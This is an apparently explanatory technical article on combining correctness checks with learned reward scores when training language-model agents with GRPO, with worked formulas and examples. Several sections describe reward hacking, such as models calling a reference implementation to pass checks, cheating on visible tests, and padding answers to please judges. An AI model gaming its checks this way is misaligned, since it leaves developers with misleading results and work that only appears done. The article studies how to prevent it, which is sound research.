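# Combining learned rewards with correctness checks when training agents on open-ended tasks

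## Checked rewards, learned rewards and tasks that need both

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring its outputs and making the high-scoring ones more likely. Some scores come from a program that checks whether an output is correct, for instance by running tests on code. Others come from a second model that estimates how good the output is. For many tasks developers now care about, neither score is enough alone, so they combine the two.

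An agent is a language model that works over several steps, calling tools and reading their results. For example, a user might ask an agent which European countries have raised their pension age since 2015, and whether this kept more people over 60 in work. The agent searches the web, reads a few dozen pages and writes a three-page answer with links to its sources.

A program can check some of this. It can compare the countries in the answer with a reference list, if somebody has compiled one, and request every link to see whether a page loads. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 5–18% of the links models cited did not resolve, and that 3–13% were invented rather than links to pages that had since gone offline. Deep research agents invented links most often. When models could run a link checker and correct themselves,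 the share of non-resolving links fell below 1%.

A working link may still not support the sentence it is attached to. And a reader, not a program, has to judge whether the answer handles the employment question sensibly, for example by separating the effect of a pension reform from that of an economic upswing. For part of its data, *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) adopted a grading scheme for research reports that covers comprehensiveness, depth of insight, instruction-following and readability, none of which has an answer key. A further difficulty, noted in *RubricEM* (2026), is that a report's quality depends on many linked decisions over a long run, so a developer learns little about which search went wrong even from a fair verdict on the finished text.

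According to *DR Tulu* (2025), most open research agents have trained on short questions with checkable answers, and that training does not extend to realistic long-form work.

### How the training works

Researchers call the model being trained the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over outputs. In each round, the policy writes several outputs for the same prompt, a reward function gives each a numerical score, and a weight update makes the higher-scoring outputs more probable and the lower-scoring ones less probable. Training repeats this process for thousands of rounds.

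One widely used algorithm for the update is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), with which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). GRPO samples a group of *G* outputs for a prompt, collects their rewards, and computes an advantage for each output:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is the output's own reward, *r̄* the average reward in the group and σ<sub>r</sub> the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The full objective also limits how much a single update can change the probabilities, and subtracts a penalty when the policy drifts from a reference copy of itself.

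DeepSeek used groups of 16. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If 4 of the 16 are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, it gets +3.87. If all 16 are correct, or none are, every reward equals the mean and the group gives no training signal. So GRPO responds only to differences within a group, and it gives rare successes a lot of weight, which helps when they are real but does damage when they are fake.

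### A check and a learned score fail differently

A check is a procedure that tests whether an output is correct. For mathematics, DeepSeek had the model put its final answer in a fixed format, and a rule compared it with the known solution. For competition programming, a compiler ran the code against prepared test cases. Training on checks alone is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

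Correctness checks often cover only part of a response. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) notes that a check on final answers cannot distinguish a policy that reasons its way to the right answer from one that guesses it and makes up the reasoning. Checks are also usually all-or-nothing. Under an exact match, an answer that names nine of ten required countries scores zero, the same as one that names none. Checks are sometimes wrong too, rejecting a correct answer in an unexpected format or passing broken code because the tests don't cover the fault. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that results on science and mathematics improved by 2.0% on average when a model that verifies answers replaced a rule-based maths check, though the check then relies on a trained model.

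A learned score is any reward that a trained model produces. The older kind comes from a reward model, which developers train on pairs of outputs labelled with the preferred one. The usual recipe fits a score *r* so that

$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

which means that a larger gap in score stands for a more confident prediction about which output people would pick. The newer kind comes from a judge, a language model prompted to grade an output. Judges often work from a rubric, a list of written criteria, often weighted, that the judge marks as met or unmet. For the pension question a rubric might ask whether the answer gives the year of each reform, and whether it mentions other explanations for rising employment. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes rubrics as decomposing quality into "checkable criteria", but a model does the checking, so the result is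 still a learned score.

Learned scores can reflect insight, clarity and balance, and they can rank two answers that both pass every check, but their accuracy on long reports is uneven. Liu and Zhong's benchmark contains 331 sets of two to four reports on the same question, matched in length to within 10% so that a preference for longer text would not help. As a judge, GPT-4.1 picked the better of two reports 92% of the time but put three in the right order only 47% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 82% on pairs and 70% on sets of three. The best conventional reward model on pairs scored 68%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

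These numbers partly measure agreement between language models, because other models chose the "right" order using rubrics specific to each question, and human reviewers removed only the cases where they disagreed completely. More importantly, the agents that wrote these reports had not been trained to get high scores from the judges being tested. A judge that is 92% accurate on ordinary reports can be much less accurate on reports from an agent trained for thousands of rounds to get high scores from that judge.

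### Reward hacking and where it happens

The central problem with learned scores is reward hacking, where training raises the reward while true quality stagnates or falls. Wang and colleagues describe it using two functions, *r\**, which represents what the developers want, and *r̃*, the proxy that training optimises instead. Hacking occurs when optimisation moves probability toward outputs that score well on *r̃* and badly on *r\**.

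Nobody observes *r\** directly, so to tell whether a gain is real, a study needs a true-quality measure that doesn't feed into the reward, such as a hidden test, a stronger panel of judges or human ratings. The reward curve alone isn't enough, because it can rise either when the agent improves or when it hacks the reward.

A policy can hack either the learned reward or the correctness check, and which one it hacks matters as much as whether it hacks at all. It can hack the learned reward by padding its answers, adopting an authoritative tone or adding headings, because those features were correlated with approval in the reward model's training data.

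*Kevin* (2025), a project that trained models to write fast code for graphics processors, gives clear examples of the second. The models were supposed to write their own version of an operation, but smaller ones often called the existing reference implementation, sometimes wrapped in error-handling code, and the check accepted the result. The developers partly blame the advantage formula. When a model cannot solve the task, the fake solutions are likely to be the only ones in the group with a positive reward, and normalisation then reinforces them disproportionately. In the example above, the +3.87 would go to a fake solution. A stronger base model cheated more subtly, rewriting only the trivial operations and not the computationally heavy ones, until the developers gave zero reward to any output that used the reference library's functions.

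*Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for studying how models cheat, records a true reward alongside the reward used in training and counts how many of the outputs that pass the visible tests do so by cheating. Models also cheated on two separate coding benchmarks, though less often on the harder one.

Neither example involves a learned score, so a better reward model would not have fixed either one. Stricter tests likewise don't prevent padded prose. A study's finding of "less reward hacking" is therefore hard to use if readers don't know which component the policy had been exploiting.

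### Measuring over-optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the standard measurement of how learned scores break down. Human ratings were too expensive to collect at the scale needed, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, then trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

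They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* outputs and keeps the one the proxy likes most. In both, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues plotted this against *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy's distribution has moved from where it started. Two simple curves fit the gold score:

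$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α is the initial rate of improvement and β is the strength of the decline, with separate values for each method. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at *d* = α/(2β) for best-of-*n* and at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. A larger proxy has a smaller β, so its peak is higher and occurs at a larger *d*. The researchers chose the form of the best-of-*n* curve using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it also fit data up to *n* = 60,000.

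Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls, rather than levelling off, mostly because optimisation leads to outputs unlike anything in the proxy's training data. Suppose longer answers were always better in that data. The proxy would then reward length without limit, even after extra length stopped helping. Well-behaved random noise in the proxy wouldn't explain the fall, because optimisation would waste some effort on the noise but still raise true quality.

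A penalty on KL divergence, a popular safeguard, worked like early stopping. It halted the policy sooner on the same curve and did not lead to a better one. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

The experiment had no correctness check, so the policy could exploit only a learned score, and the experiment doesn't show how a check would have changed the curve. It measured true quality with a gold model from the same family as the proxies, so it cannot detect errors that the gold model and proxies share, or any gap between what labellers choose and what people want.

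Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, to find out how much the amount of preference data matters. In their model the gain in true quality cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows, *M* the number of comparisons, σ the spread of true quality among responses and *p* the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. The square root of a logarithm grows extremely slowly. Once data is the bottleneck, doubling the achievable gain takes roughly the fourth power of the number of comparisons: a developer with a thousand would need about a trillion. The derivation assumes that quality is normally distributed and independent across responses, which is a strong simplification, but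 the predicted shape fit their experiments closely (R² of 97–99%). Those experiments used best-of-*n* and a related reweighting method rather than full reinforcement learning.

If that is even approximately right, more labels will not make a learned score reliable under heavy optimisation. But the bound applies only to what can be learned from a fixed set of comparisons. A check run on every new output adds information that the preference data lacks, which is one reason to expect a combination of the two to withstand more optimisation than a learned score alone.

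### DeepSeek-R1 and what came after

In 2025, DeepSeek addressed the problem by limiting its use of learned rewards. It used only rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic, reasoning that neural reward models are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training. For general requests it used reward models, but added preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning.

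*DeepSeek-R1* includes a plot of the reward model exploitation its developers were worried about. As training against the helpfulness reward model went on, the reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, declined. The reward model had learned from 66,000 comparisons labelled by an earlier DeepSeek model, with preferred and rejected answers of similar length, so balancing for length did not prevent the problem. The plot shows that optimizing for the helpfulness reward somewhat reduced the policy's reasoning ability, but because Codeforces measures programming, it does not show whether the answers also became less helpful.

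Using the learned score in small amounts seems to have helped. Over the whole final stage, the model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general answers, rose from 62.1 to 87.6, and its Codeforces rating rose from 1746 to 2029. But AlpacaEval uses a language model as the judge, so some of that gain could be polish that such a judge scores highly.

*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate the model, describes how many researchers turned to rule-based rewards because reward models are so prone to hacking. Rule-based rewards work for mathematics, but they offer little to someone training an agent on an open-ended task such as writing a pension report.

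By 2026, learned scores had returned in a different form. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) still uses GRPO, with rules and test cases where they suffice. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek has replaced reward models that output only a number with the policy itself, which grades outputs using rubrics. The policy is trained to grade and to answer at the same time. DeepSeek calls the resulting scores highly robust, but a model grading its own work may miss the same errors it tends to make.

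DeepSeek-R1 mostly used its two kinds of reward on separate prompts, with rules scoring maths problems and a reward model scoring general requests. The pension report needs both, because its three pages contain links that a program can test and an argument that only a reader can assess. A developer has to combine the two scores into one reward, perhaps by adding them or by counting the learned score only when the check passes. It is still an open question which of these combinations keep the learned score useful without letting the policy exploit it.

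## The ways to combine a check with a learned score

Let *c* be the result of the check, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and let *s* be the learned score on a scale from 0 to 1. Each method uses a formula to combine *c* and *s* into one reward. Formulas that look alike can push training in opposite directions on the same outputs.

Suppose the check tests whether an answer to the pension question names the right countries, and a judge scores how well the answer handles the employment question. Of four answers, A names the right countries but argues thinly (*c* = 1, *s* = 0.3). B names the right countries and argues well (*c* = 1, *s* = 0.8). C names the wrong countries but makes the most persuasive case (*c* = 0, *s* = 0.9). D names the wrong countries and argues badly (*c* = 0, *s* = 0.2).

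### Weighted sums

The simplest combination adds the two numbers, each times a fixed weight:

$$R = w_c\,c + w_s\,s$$

A developer who cares more about the argument than the list might weight the check at 0.3 and the score at 0.7. The rewards are then 0.51 for A, 0.86 for B, 0.63 for C and 0.14 for D, with a mean of 0.535. C is above the mean and A is below it, so GRPO makes persuasive wrong answers like C more likely and plain correct ones like A less likely.

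In general, a failing output outranks a passing one when

$$w_s\,(s_{\text{fail}} - s_{\text{pass}}) > w_c$$

With these weights, the gap in learned score has to exceed 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. C overtakes A because its score is 0.6 higher, but it stays behind B because its score is only 0.1 higher. Two scores between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1, so a developer can rule out overtaking by making the check weight larger than the score weight.

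In practice, whether a failing output can outscore a passing one depends on how widely the judge's scores vary. If they all fall between 0.6 and 0.8, no failing output can outscore a passing one, even with a weight of 0.3 on the check and 0.7 on the judge's score. A developer who tests the weights on an untrained policy may see a similarly narrow range and conclude that the weights are safe. Training can then widen the range, because it favours outputs with unusually high scores.

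A weighted sum of the check and the learned score works with a graded check or a pass-or-fail one, and a good answer that the check wrongly rejects still earns the learned part of its reward. Only the ratio of the two weights affects the ranking, so there is one coefficient to tune. *V-Rubrics* (2026), on training models to answer questions about images, combines an answer check and a judged rubric with a single weight α. *MagicSelector* (2026), on choosing tools for agents, has separate weights for an objective retrieval reward and a learned preference reward. The preference reward compares the output with a human-written reference, so a score of 0.5 means the output is as good as the reference.

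Sums often have more than two terms. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a long practical account of reinforcement learning, describes a search agent whose reward had five terms, one for correctness, one for grounding the answer in retrieved passages, and penalties for tool calls, repeated queries and malformed calls. Rules computed all five, but the arithmetic would be the same with a learned score. Each extra term needs its own weight, and the correctness weight has to exceed everything the other terms can contribute together.

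The book argues that retuning such weights only replaces one exploit with another, because each behaviour term adds reward whether or not the answer is right. This holds when every answer in a group is wrong, since only the behaviour terms then distinguish the outputs, whatever their weights. But a large enough weight on correctness ranks every right answer above every wrong one, so the claim is too strong for groups that contain both.

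In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026) train a model to write software tools and pass the judge's score to the training algorithm as a separate reward with its own coefficient. Even with the rewards separated, a tool that solves none of its 16 test questions can still earn credit from the judge.

### Banded scores

A banded score confines passing outputs to one range of rewards and failing outputs to a lower one. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024), on a family of mathematics models, contains an early version:

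$$R = \sigma(0.5\,r_m) + (c - 1)$$

Here *r<sub>m</sub>* is the raw output of a reward model, which can be any number, and σ is the logistic function, which maps it to a value between 0 and 1. Correct answers therefore score between 0 and 1, and wrong ones between −1 and 0.

If *s* is the squeezed score, the formula is *s* + *c* − 1, an equally weighted sum minus a constant that drops out when GRPO subtracts the group mean. One paper uses this formula as a safeguard, while *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) uses the equivalent *c* + *s* as a weaker baseline for its own method, which multiplies the two.

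The two methods differ in where *s* comes from. Qwen's reward model learned from solutions labelled by whether their final answer was correct, so a high score on a failing solution is some evidence that the solution was nearly correct. Damani and colleagues use a discriminator, a model that learns to distinguish human-written outputs from the policy's, so a high score means only that an output looks human-written.

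On the four pension answers, *s* + *c* − 1 gives 0.3, 0.8, −0.1 and −0.8, with a mean of 0.05. C is now below the mean, so training discourages it, though much less than D. If all four had failed, the learned score alone would have decided the ranking, and the most persuasive wrong answer would have ranked first. The Qwen developers made such groups rare by training only on problems that earlier models had solved in two to five of eight attempts.

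Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, set the bands separately for each group of outputs. Their method, HERO, splits the group into passes and failures and rescales the reward-model scores within each set, so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. With *s′* for the rescaled score,

$$R = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha s' & \text{if } c = 0 \\ (1-\beta) + 2\beta s' & \text{if } c = 1 \end{cases}$$

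Failures get a reward between −α and α, and passes get one between 1 − β and 1 + β. These ranges are separate only if α + β is less than 1, but the method doesn't require this and allows each coefficient to go up to 1. If both are 1, a failure can get a reward as high as 1 and a pass can get one as low as 0.

Rescaling also stretches small differences, so two passing answers with almost identical reward model scores end up at opposite ends of the band, and a wide band turns noise into reward. HERO has a second factor, with three more coefficients, that gives each prompt between half and double weight depending on how much the reward model's scores vary.

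### Correctness gates

Under a correctness gate, the learned score counts only if the output passes. The plainest version is a product:

$$R = c \cdot s$$

Damani and colleagues use this form, with the discriminator's probability as *s*. The expected reward is then the pass rate times the average learned score among passing outputs, so the policy can gain by passing more often or by scoring better when it passes. This form has no coefficient to tune, but the score must never be negative. If a developer multiplied *c* by a raw reward-model output of −2, a correct answer would receive −2 and a wrong one 0, so training would favor the wrong answer.

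A second version pays a fixed reward for passing and adds a gated bonus:

$$R = c\,(1 + w\,s)$$

The only coefficient, *w*, sets how much quality matters compared with passing. The table applies the main forms to the four answers. Each cell gives the reward, with its distance from the group mean in brackets.

| Answer | Sum, 0.3*c* + 0.7*s* | Band, *s* + *c* − 1 | Product, *c*·*s* | Gated bonus, *w* = 0.2 |
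|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: passes, *s* = 0.3 | 0.51 (−0.025) | 0.3 (+0.25) | 0.3 (+0.025) | 1.06 (+0.505) |
| B: passes, *s* = 0.8 | 0.86 (+0.325) | 0.8 (+0.75) | 0.8 (+0.525) | 1.16 (+0.605) |
| C: fails, *s* = 0.9 | 0.63 (+0.095) | −0.1 (−0.15) | 0 (−0.275) | 0 (−0.555) |
| D: fails, *s* = 0.2 | 0.14 (−0.395) | −0.8 (−0.85) | 0 (−0.275) | 0 (−0.555) |

The product reverses what the sum did to A and C, but leaves A only slightly above the mean. If A's score were 0.2 instead of 0.3, the products would be 0.2, 0.8, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. A would then fall below the mean, and training would discourage a correct answer. With the gated bonus, A would earn 1.04 against a mean of 0.55, and *w* would have to exceed 10 before A fell below the mean in this group.

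So the product protects against C but doesn't always favour A, and a developer who wants every correct answer reinforced needs the fixed reward for passing. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which can magnify the effect of a small *w*.

Some developers choose a large bonus on purpose. *StructReward* (2026), a paper on reasoning about images, gives a correct final answer 0.25 and lets the gated process term add 0.75, so *w* = 3 before a small consistency bonus. Its process term measures overlap with reference steps and uses no learned score. If a learned score replaced it, most of the reward for a correct answer would come from the part that a policy can exploit.

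Gates rely heavily on the check. They give nothing to an answer that is wrongly rejected, however good it is, and the full bonus to one that is wrongly accepted. Tao and colleagues tested three rule-based checkers on mathematics problems whose answers are hard to verify. The checkers almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they accepted only 10%, 39% and 68% of the correct ones. Using the strictest checker as a gate would have given zero reward to nine in ten correct answers. If no answer in a group passes, the group still gives no training signal.

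A partial gate softens this by letting failures keep some credit. *Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) multiplies the credit for intermediate steps by

$$g(c) = \eta + (1 - \eta)\,c$$

with η = 0.25, so that wrong answers keep a quarter of it. The credit there comes from tests and other program checks, but the same factor would work on a learned score. Applied to the learned part of the sum above, it would cut C's reward from 0.63 to 0.16 and put A back above the mean. An all-wrong group would again produce a signal, and with it the risk of reinforcing the best-looking failure. The full design has eight weights besides η, which is a lot to tune.

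Gates also save computation. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) gives a bonus to solutions whose effect on the model's weights resembles that of an expert solution. This bonus takes a lot of computation, and the method calculates it only for outputs that pass the check. In a group of 16 outputs with 4 correct answers, a gated judge grades only 4, while a sum or a banded score needs grades for all 16. The saving is largest early in training, when most outputs fail.

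### Soft gates on graded checks

Many checks return a grade. If the pension answer names nine of the ten right countries, a developer may want to open the gate most of the way. With *a* for a graded check between 0 and 1, a soft gate has the form

$$R = a + g(a)\,w\,s$$

where *g* rises with *a*. *What Broke & Why* replaced its five-term sum with a reward of this kind. Its *a* is F1, a measure of overlap between the agent's answer and the reference, and its gate is *g*(*a*) = *a*·σ(*a*). The gate is 0 when *a* is 0, 0.31 when *a* is 0.5 and 0.73 when *a* is 1. The gate itself has no coefficient, though each term behind it keeps its own weight.

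The book gives two reasons against a hard gate. The first is that a sudden jump from 0 to 1 makes the reward impossible to differentiate and the updates unstable. This mostly doesn't apply to GRPO, which differentiates the probability of the sampled text and uses the reward only as a multiplier. The second, better reason is that an almost correct answer gets no credit for good behaviour under a hard gate, so the policy learns less from near misses.

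But soft gates sometimes let a high learned score make up for lower accuracy, which hard gates prevent. With *w* = 1, an answer with *a* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.9 gets a reward of 0.78, while a more accurate answer with *a* = 0.7 and *s* = 0.1 gets only 0.75. With *w* = 0.5, the order reverses. A fully wrong answer still gets no reward, but the weight matters as much for ranking partly right answers as it does in a sum.

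Whether to gate penalties is a separate decision from whether to gate rewards. *What Broke & Why* gates its penalties along with the grounding reward, so an agent that makes forty redundant searches and then answers wrongly is not penalized for the searches. *LexiHorizon* (2026), on training agents for long searches, gates only a bonus for search effort and keeps the penalties for malformed or repetitive runs as a separate term. It multiplies the bonus by an accuracy grade of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. A judge assigns this grade, so a policy that fools the judge gets the accuracy reward and also unlocks the bonus.

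*GRASP* (2026), also on search agents, uses a threshold. The agent gets a bonus for finishing in few turns only if its answer reward exceeds 0.5, which keeps it from gaining by guessing early. A threshold is easy to explain, but it adds a number to choose, and two nearly identical answers can fall on opposite sides of it.

### Vetoes and all-pass rubrics

The learned score is often a combination in its own right. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the usual formula for a rubric with criteria *i*, weights *w<sub>i</sub>* and verdicts *v<sub>i</sub>* of 0 or 1:

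$$s = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

Criteria with negative weights describe things to avoid, and clipping keeps the result between 0 and 1. Because the score is a weighted sum, an answer that misses the most important criterion can make up the lost points on easier ones. For example, a pension report with invented figures could recover its points through good headings and a clear summary.

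Under a veto, a single critical violation cancels the reward. With *K* critical criteria,

$$R = s \prod_{k=1}^{K} v_k$$

A correctness gate is the special case in which passing the check is the only critical criterion. The product has no coefficient to set, but someone has to decide which criteria are critical. *CARE* (2026) treats only criteria written to block particular hacks as critical, and says this makes hacking "categorically unprofitable". That can be true only of hacks that the criteria describe and the verifier catches.

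*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if an answer scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or if it only partly meets two of them. An answer also gets zero if it contains repetition loops or mixes languages.

A judge's veto can also override a correct answer. In *V-Rubrics*, a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for both the rubric and the final answer, so the learned judge gates the correctness check. The judge is given the response and the criterion but not the image, and a single false alarm removes all credit for a correct answer.

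A milder veto penalizes only part of the score or caps the total. In *RUBAS* (2026), on agent safety, breaking a strict criterion gives a penalty score to one dimension of the rubric, and the other dimensions still count. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, distinguishes "gates", which set the score to zero, from "blockers", which cap it, for example at 0.60. It gives partial credit because four of the models tested solved only 1.0–3.8% of tasks completely, and a pass-or-fail score could barely separate them. The benchmark uses this formula for evaluation. As a training reward, a cap would treat all blocked outputs above it alike. With a cap of 0.60, two blocked answers worth 0.7 and 0.9 would both earn 0.60.

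*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) sorts criteria into those that are required, those that can only add reward, and those that can only subtract it. The last two groups each have a coefficient. Both coefficients were zero in training, so the reward was the fraction of required criteria that the answer met.

An all-pass rubric makes every criterion critical. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, write it as

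$$R = \prod_{k=1}^{K} v_k$$

This turns a rubric into something like a check, with a reward of 0 or 1 and no weights, though a model still gives the verdicts. Tian and colleagues point out that the reward is also very sparse. If an agent meets each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, it passes a 10-item rubric 35% of the time and a 20-item rubric 12% of the time. The judge's errors compound in the same way. A judge that wrongly rejects 5% of the criteria an answer meets would fail about two thirds of perfect answers on a 20-item rubric.

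*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) notes that all-or-nothing scoring and the fraction of criteria met both have problems as training rewards. *AdvancedIF* (2025), a paper on following complicated instructions, compared the two. On its own benchmark, the model scored 51.4 before training, 53.6 after training with the fraction of criteria met, and 58.1 after training with the all-or-nothing reward. The results table gives 55.7 for an equal mixture of the two rewards, but the mixture's three category scores average only 52.8, so it is unclear whether the mixture did better than the fraction alone.

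The benchmark counts an answer as successful only if it meets every criterion, and the all-pass reward trains for the same goal. In one of the three categories, multi-turn conversations, the fractional reward did better, scoring 64.4 against 56.4 for the all-pass reward.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes an option in between, which is to group criteria that must all be met together and then take a weighted average over the groups. For the pension report, the year of a reform and a link that supports it could form one group, so that the agent earns nothing for a year without a supporting link.

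### Fallback use

Under fallback use, the learned score counts only where the check gives no training signal. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, apply this to mathematics with a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. If a group contains both correct and incorrect solutions, training uses ordinary GRPO on the check and ignores the learned score. If every solution in the group fails, the learned score takes over:

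$$\text{signal} = \begin{cases} \text{GRPO advantage from } c & \text{if some outputs pass and some fail} \\ \text{normalised learned score} & \text{if all outputs fail} \end{cases}$$

For each step of a failed solution, VeriGate adds the step's score to those of all later steps and compares the total with the group average. When every solution passes, VeriGate does not use the learned score, because the policy can already solve the problem. It has no weight to balance the learned score against the check.

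On the four pension answers, fallback use would give rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The two correct answers, A and B, gain equally, regardless of how the judge scored them. If the check had rejected all four, the judge's scores alone would have set the rewards, and C would have gained most.

Fallback use is therefore the opposite of a correctness gate, although Agrawal and colleagues call their method "verifier-gated". A correctness gate uses the learned score only to rank outputs that have passed the check, while a fallback uses it only when nothing has passed. A judge of style or argument suits a gate because its scores are useful once the facts are right. A fallback needs a score that can tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt, which a judge of persuasive writing can't provide.

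On hard problems, a developer who adopts a fallback may be training mostly on the learned score, because all the outputs in a group often fail the check. With a pass rate *p* and groups of *G* outputs, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*G*</sup>, which is 66% at a pass rate of 5% and a group size of 8. Agrawal and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got no reward on 46% of the problems in MATH, a standard training set, and on 83% of those in the harder DAPO-MATH. After one round of ordinary GRPO training, the shares were still 40% and 78%.

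## What the mathematics says about each combination

The four pension answers showed how each formula ranks individual outputs. But training changes a whole policy, and GRPO does this using advantages rather than raw rewards. Averaging over many outputs and normalising within a group both change what a combination rewards.

### Trading correctness for learned score

Let *p* be the pass rate. The average reward under a weighted sum is

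$$E[R] = w_c\,p + w_s\,E[s]$$

so a policy can lose correct answers and still gain reward if its average learned score rises enough. With weights of 0.3 on the check and 0.7 on the score, a rise of 0.043 in the average score makes up for a loss of ten percentage points in the pass rate.

If the check weight is larger than the score weight, a failing output can't earn more reward than a passing one, but training can still favour a policy that passes less often and has a higher average score. Suppose the check weight is 0.6 and the score weight is 0.4, and the pension agent can spend its limited steps on verifying countries or on polishing its prose. A policy that verifies passes 50% of the time with an average score of 0.5, which earns 0.50. A policy that polishes passes 40% of the time with an average score of 0.7, which earns 0.52, so training favours polishing.

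The product of check and score allows the same trade. With *m* for the mean score among passing outputs, its average is

$$E[c \cdot s] = P(c=1)\,E[s \mid c=1] = p\,m$$

If the scores above also hold among passing outputs, the verifying policy earns 0.25 and the polishing one 0.28. Damani and colleagues say the gate makes correctness the primary objective. That is true of single outputs, because a failing one earns zero, but a policy can still give up some correct answers to make the remaining ones score higher.

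The gated bonus includes a fixed reward for passing, which limits how many correct answers a policy can lose and still increase its average reward by raising the learned score. The average reward is *p*(1 + *wm*), and with *w* = 0.2 the verifying policy gets 0.55 and the polishing policy gets 0.46. Since *m* lies between 0 and 1, no improvement in the learned score can make up for losing more than a fraction *w*/(1 + *w*) of the correct answers, which is 17% for *w* = 0.2 and 75% for *w* = 3.

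The factorisation also shows that, before any normalisation, a gate puts little pressure on the learned score early in training, when the pass rate is low, and much more as the pass rate rises. A small change in *pm* equals *m* times the change in *p*, plus *p* times the change in *m*. With *m* = 0.5 and a pass rate of 5%, raising the pass rate by 0.01 increases *pm* ten times as much as raising the score by 0.01. At a pass rate of 95%, raising the score by 0.01 increases *pm* almost twice as much as raising the pass rate by the same amount.

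### Partial credit for broken outputs

Tam and colleagues worked through the compensation problem for SMITH, their system for training a model to write tools. Each tool consists of code and a schema, which tells another model how to call it. An early version of the reward summed a structural check, the share of test questions the tool solved, and a judge's score with a weight of 0.5. If the schema named a function missing from the code, the tool could not run and the structural check gave it zero, but the judge's scoring rule only halved its score.

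A broken tool with a judge score of 0.4 would therefore earn 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. GRPO reinforces any output above the group mean *r̄*, and

$$0.5\,r_{\text{judge}} > \bar{r} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad r_{\text{judge}} > 2\bar{r}$$

so training would make this tool more likely whenever the group mean was below 0.2. Tam and colleagues call this a gradient leak, and recommend setting the judge's score to zero whenever the structural check fails.

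Working tools earned about 2 in this system, so a single one in a group of eight raises the mean reward to at least 0.25, which is more than the broken tool earned. With these rewards, the leak occurs only when no tool in the group works. *CoRPO* (2025) notes that training often reinforces failures in this way early on and on hard tasks.

In the training run behind the analysis, the share of tools with a missing function rose from 0% at step 5 to 13.5% at step 6. But the system stopped scoring such tools before they reached the judge, so they earned no reward and the leak cannot have reinforced them. Tam and colleagues think the judge had encouraged the use of many helper functions in tools that still worked, and that this style later broke the naming rule. The algebra supports their advice to gate the judge. But the run does not show that gating would have helped, because in effect it already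 had a gate against this failure and the failure spread anyway.

### How normalisation cancels the weight

A developer who distrusts a judge might give its score a small weight. In a group where every output fails, this does nothing. The check contributes zero to every reward, so output *i* earns *w·s<sub>i</sub>*, and the GRPO advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{w s_i - w\bar{s}}{w\,\sigma_s + \epsilon} \approx \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma_s}$$

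where σ<sub>s</sub> is the standard deviation of the learned scores and ε is a tiny constant, often 10<sup>−6</sup>, that prevents division by zero. The weight cancels. Four failing answers with scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 get advantages of −1.26, −0.63, +0.63 and +1.26, whether the weight is 0.7 or 0.01. Scores of 0.500, 0.505, 0.515 and 0.520 give exactly the same advantages, even if the differences are only noise.

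*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) proved this cancellation for groups in which every attempt fails and tested it on agents doing simulated household tasks. The agents got a small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. Whether its coefficient was 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1, the largest advantages in all-fail groups were about the same size, and every run collapsed. The agents learned to stay where observations were predictable and finished with success rates of 0–1%, compared with 49.5% without the extra reward.

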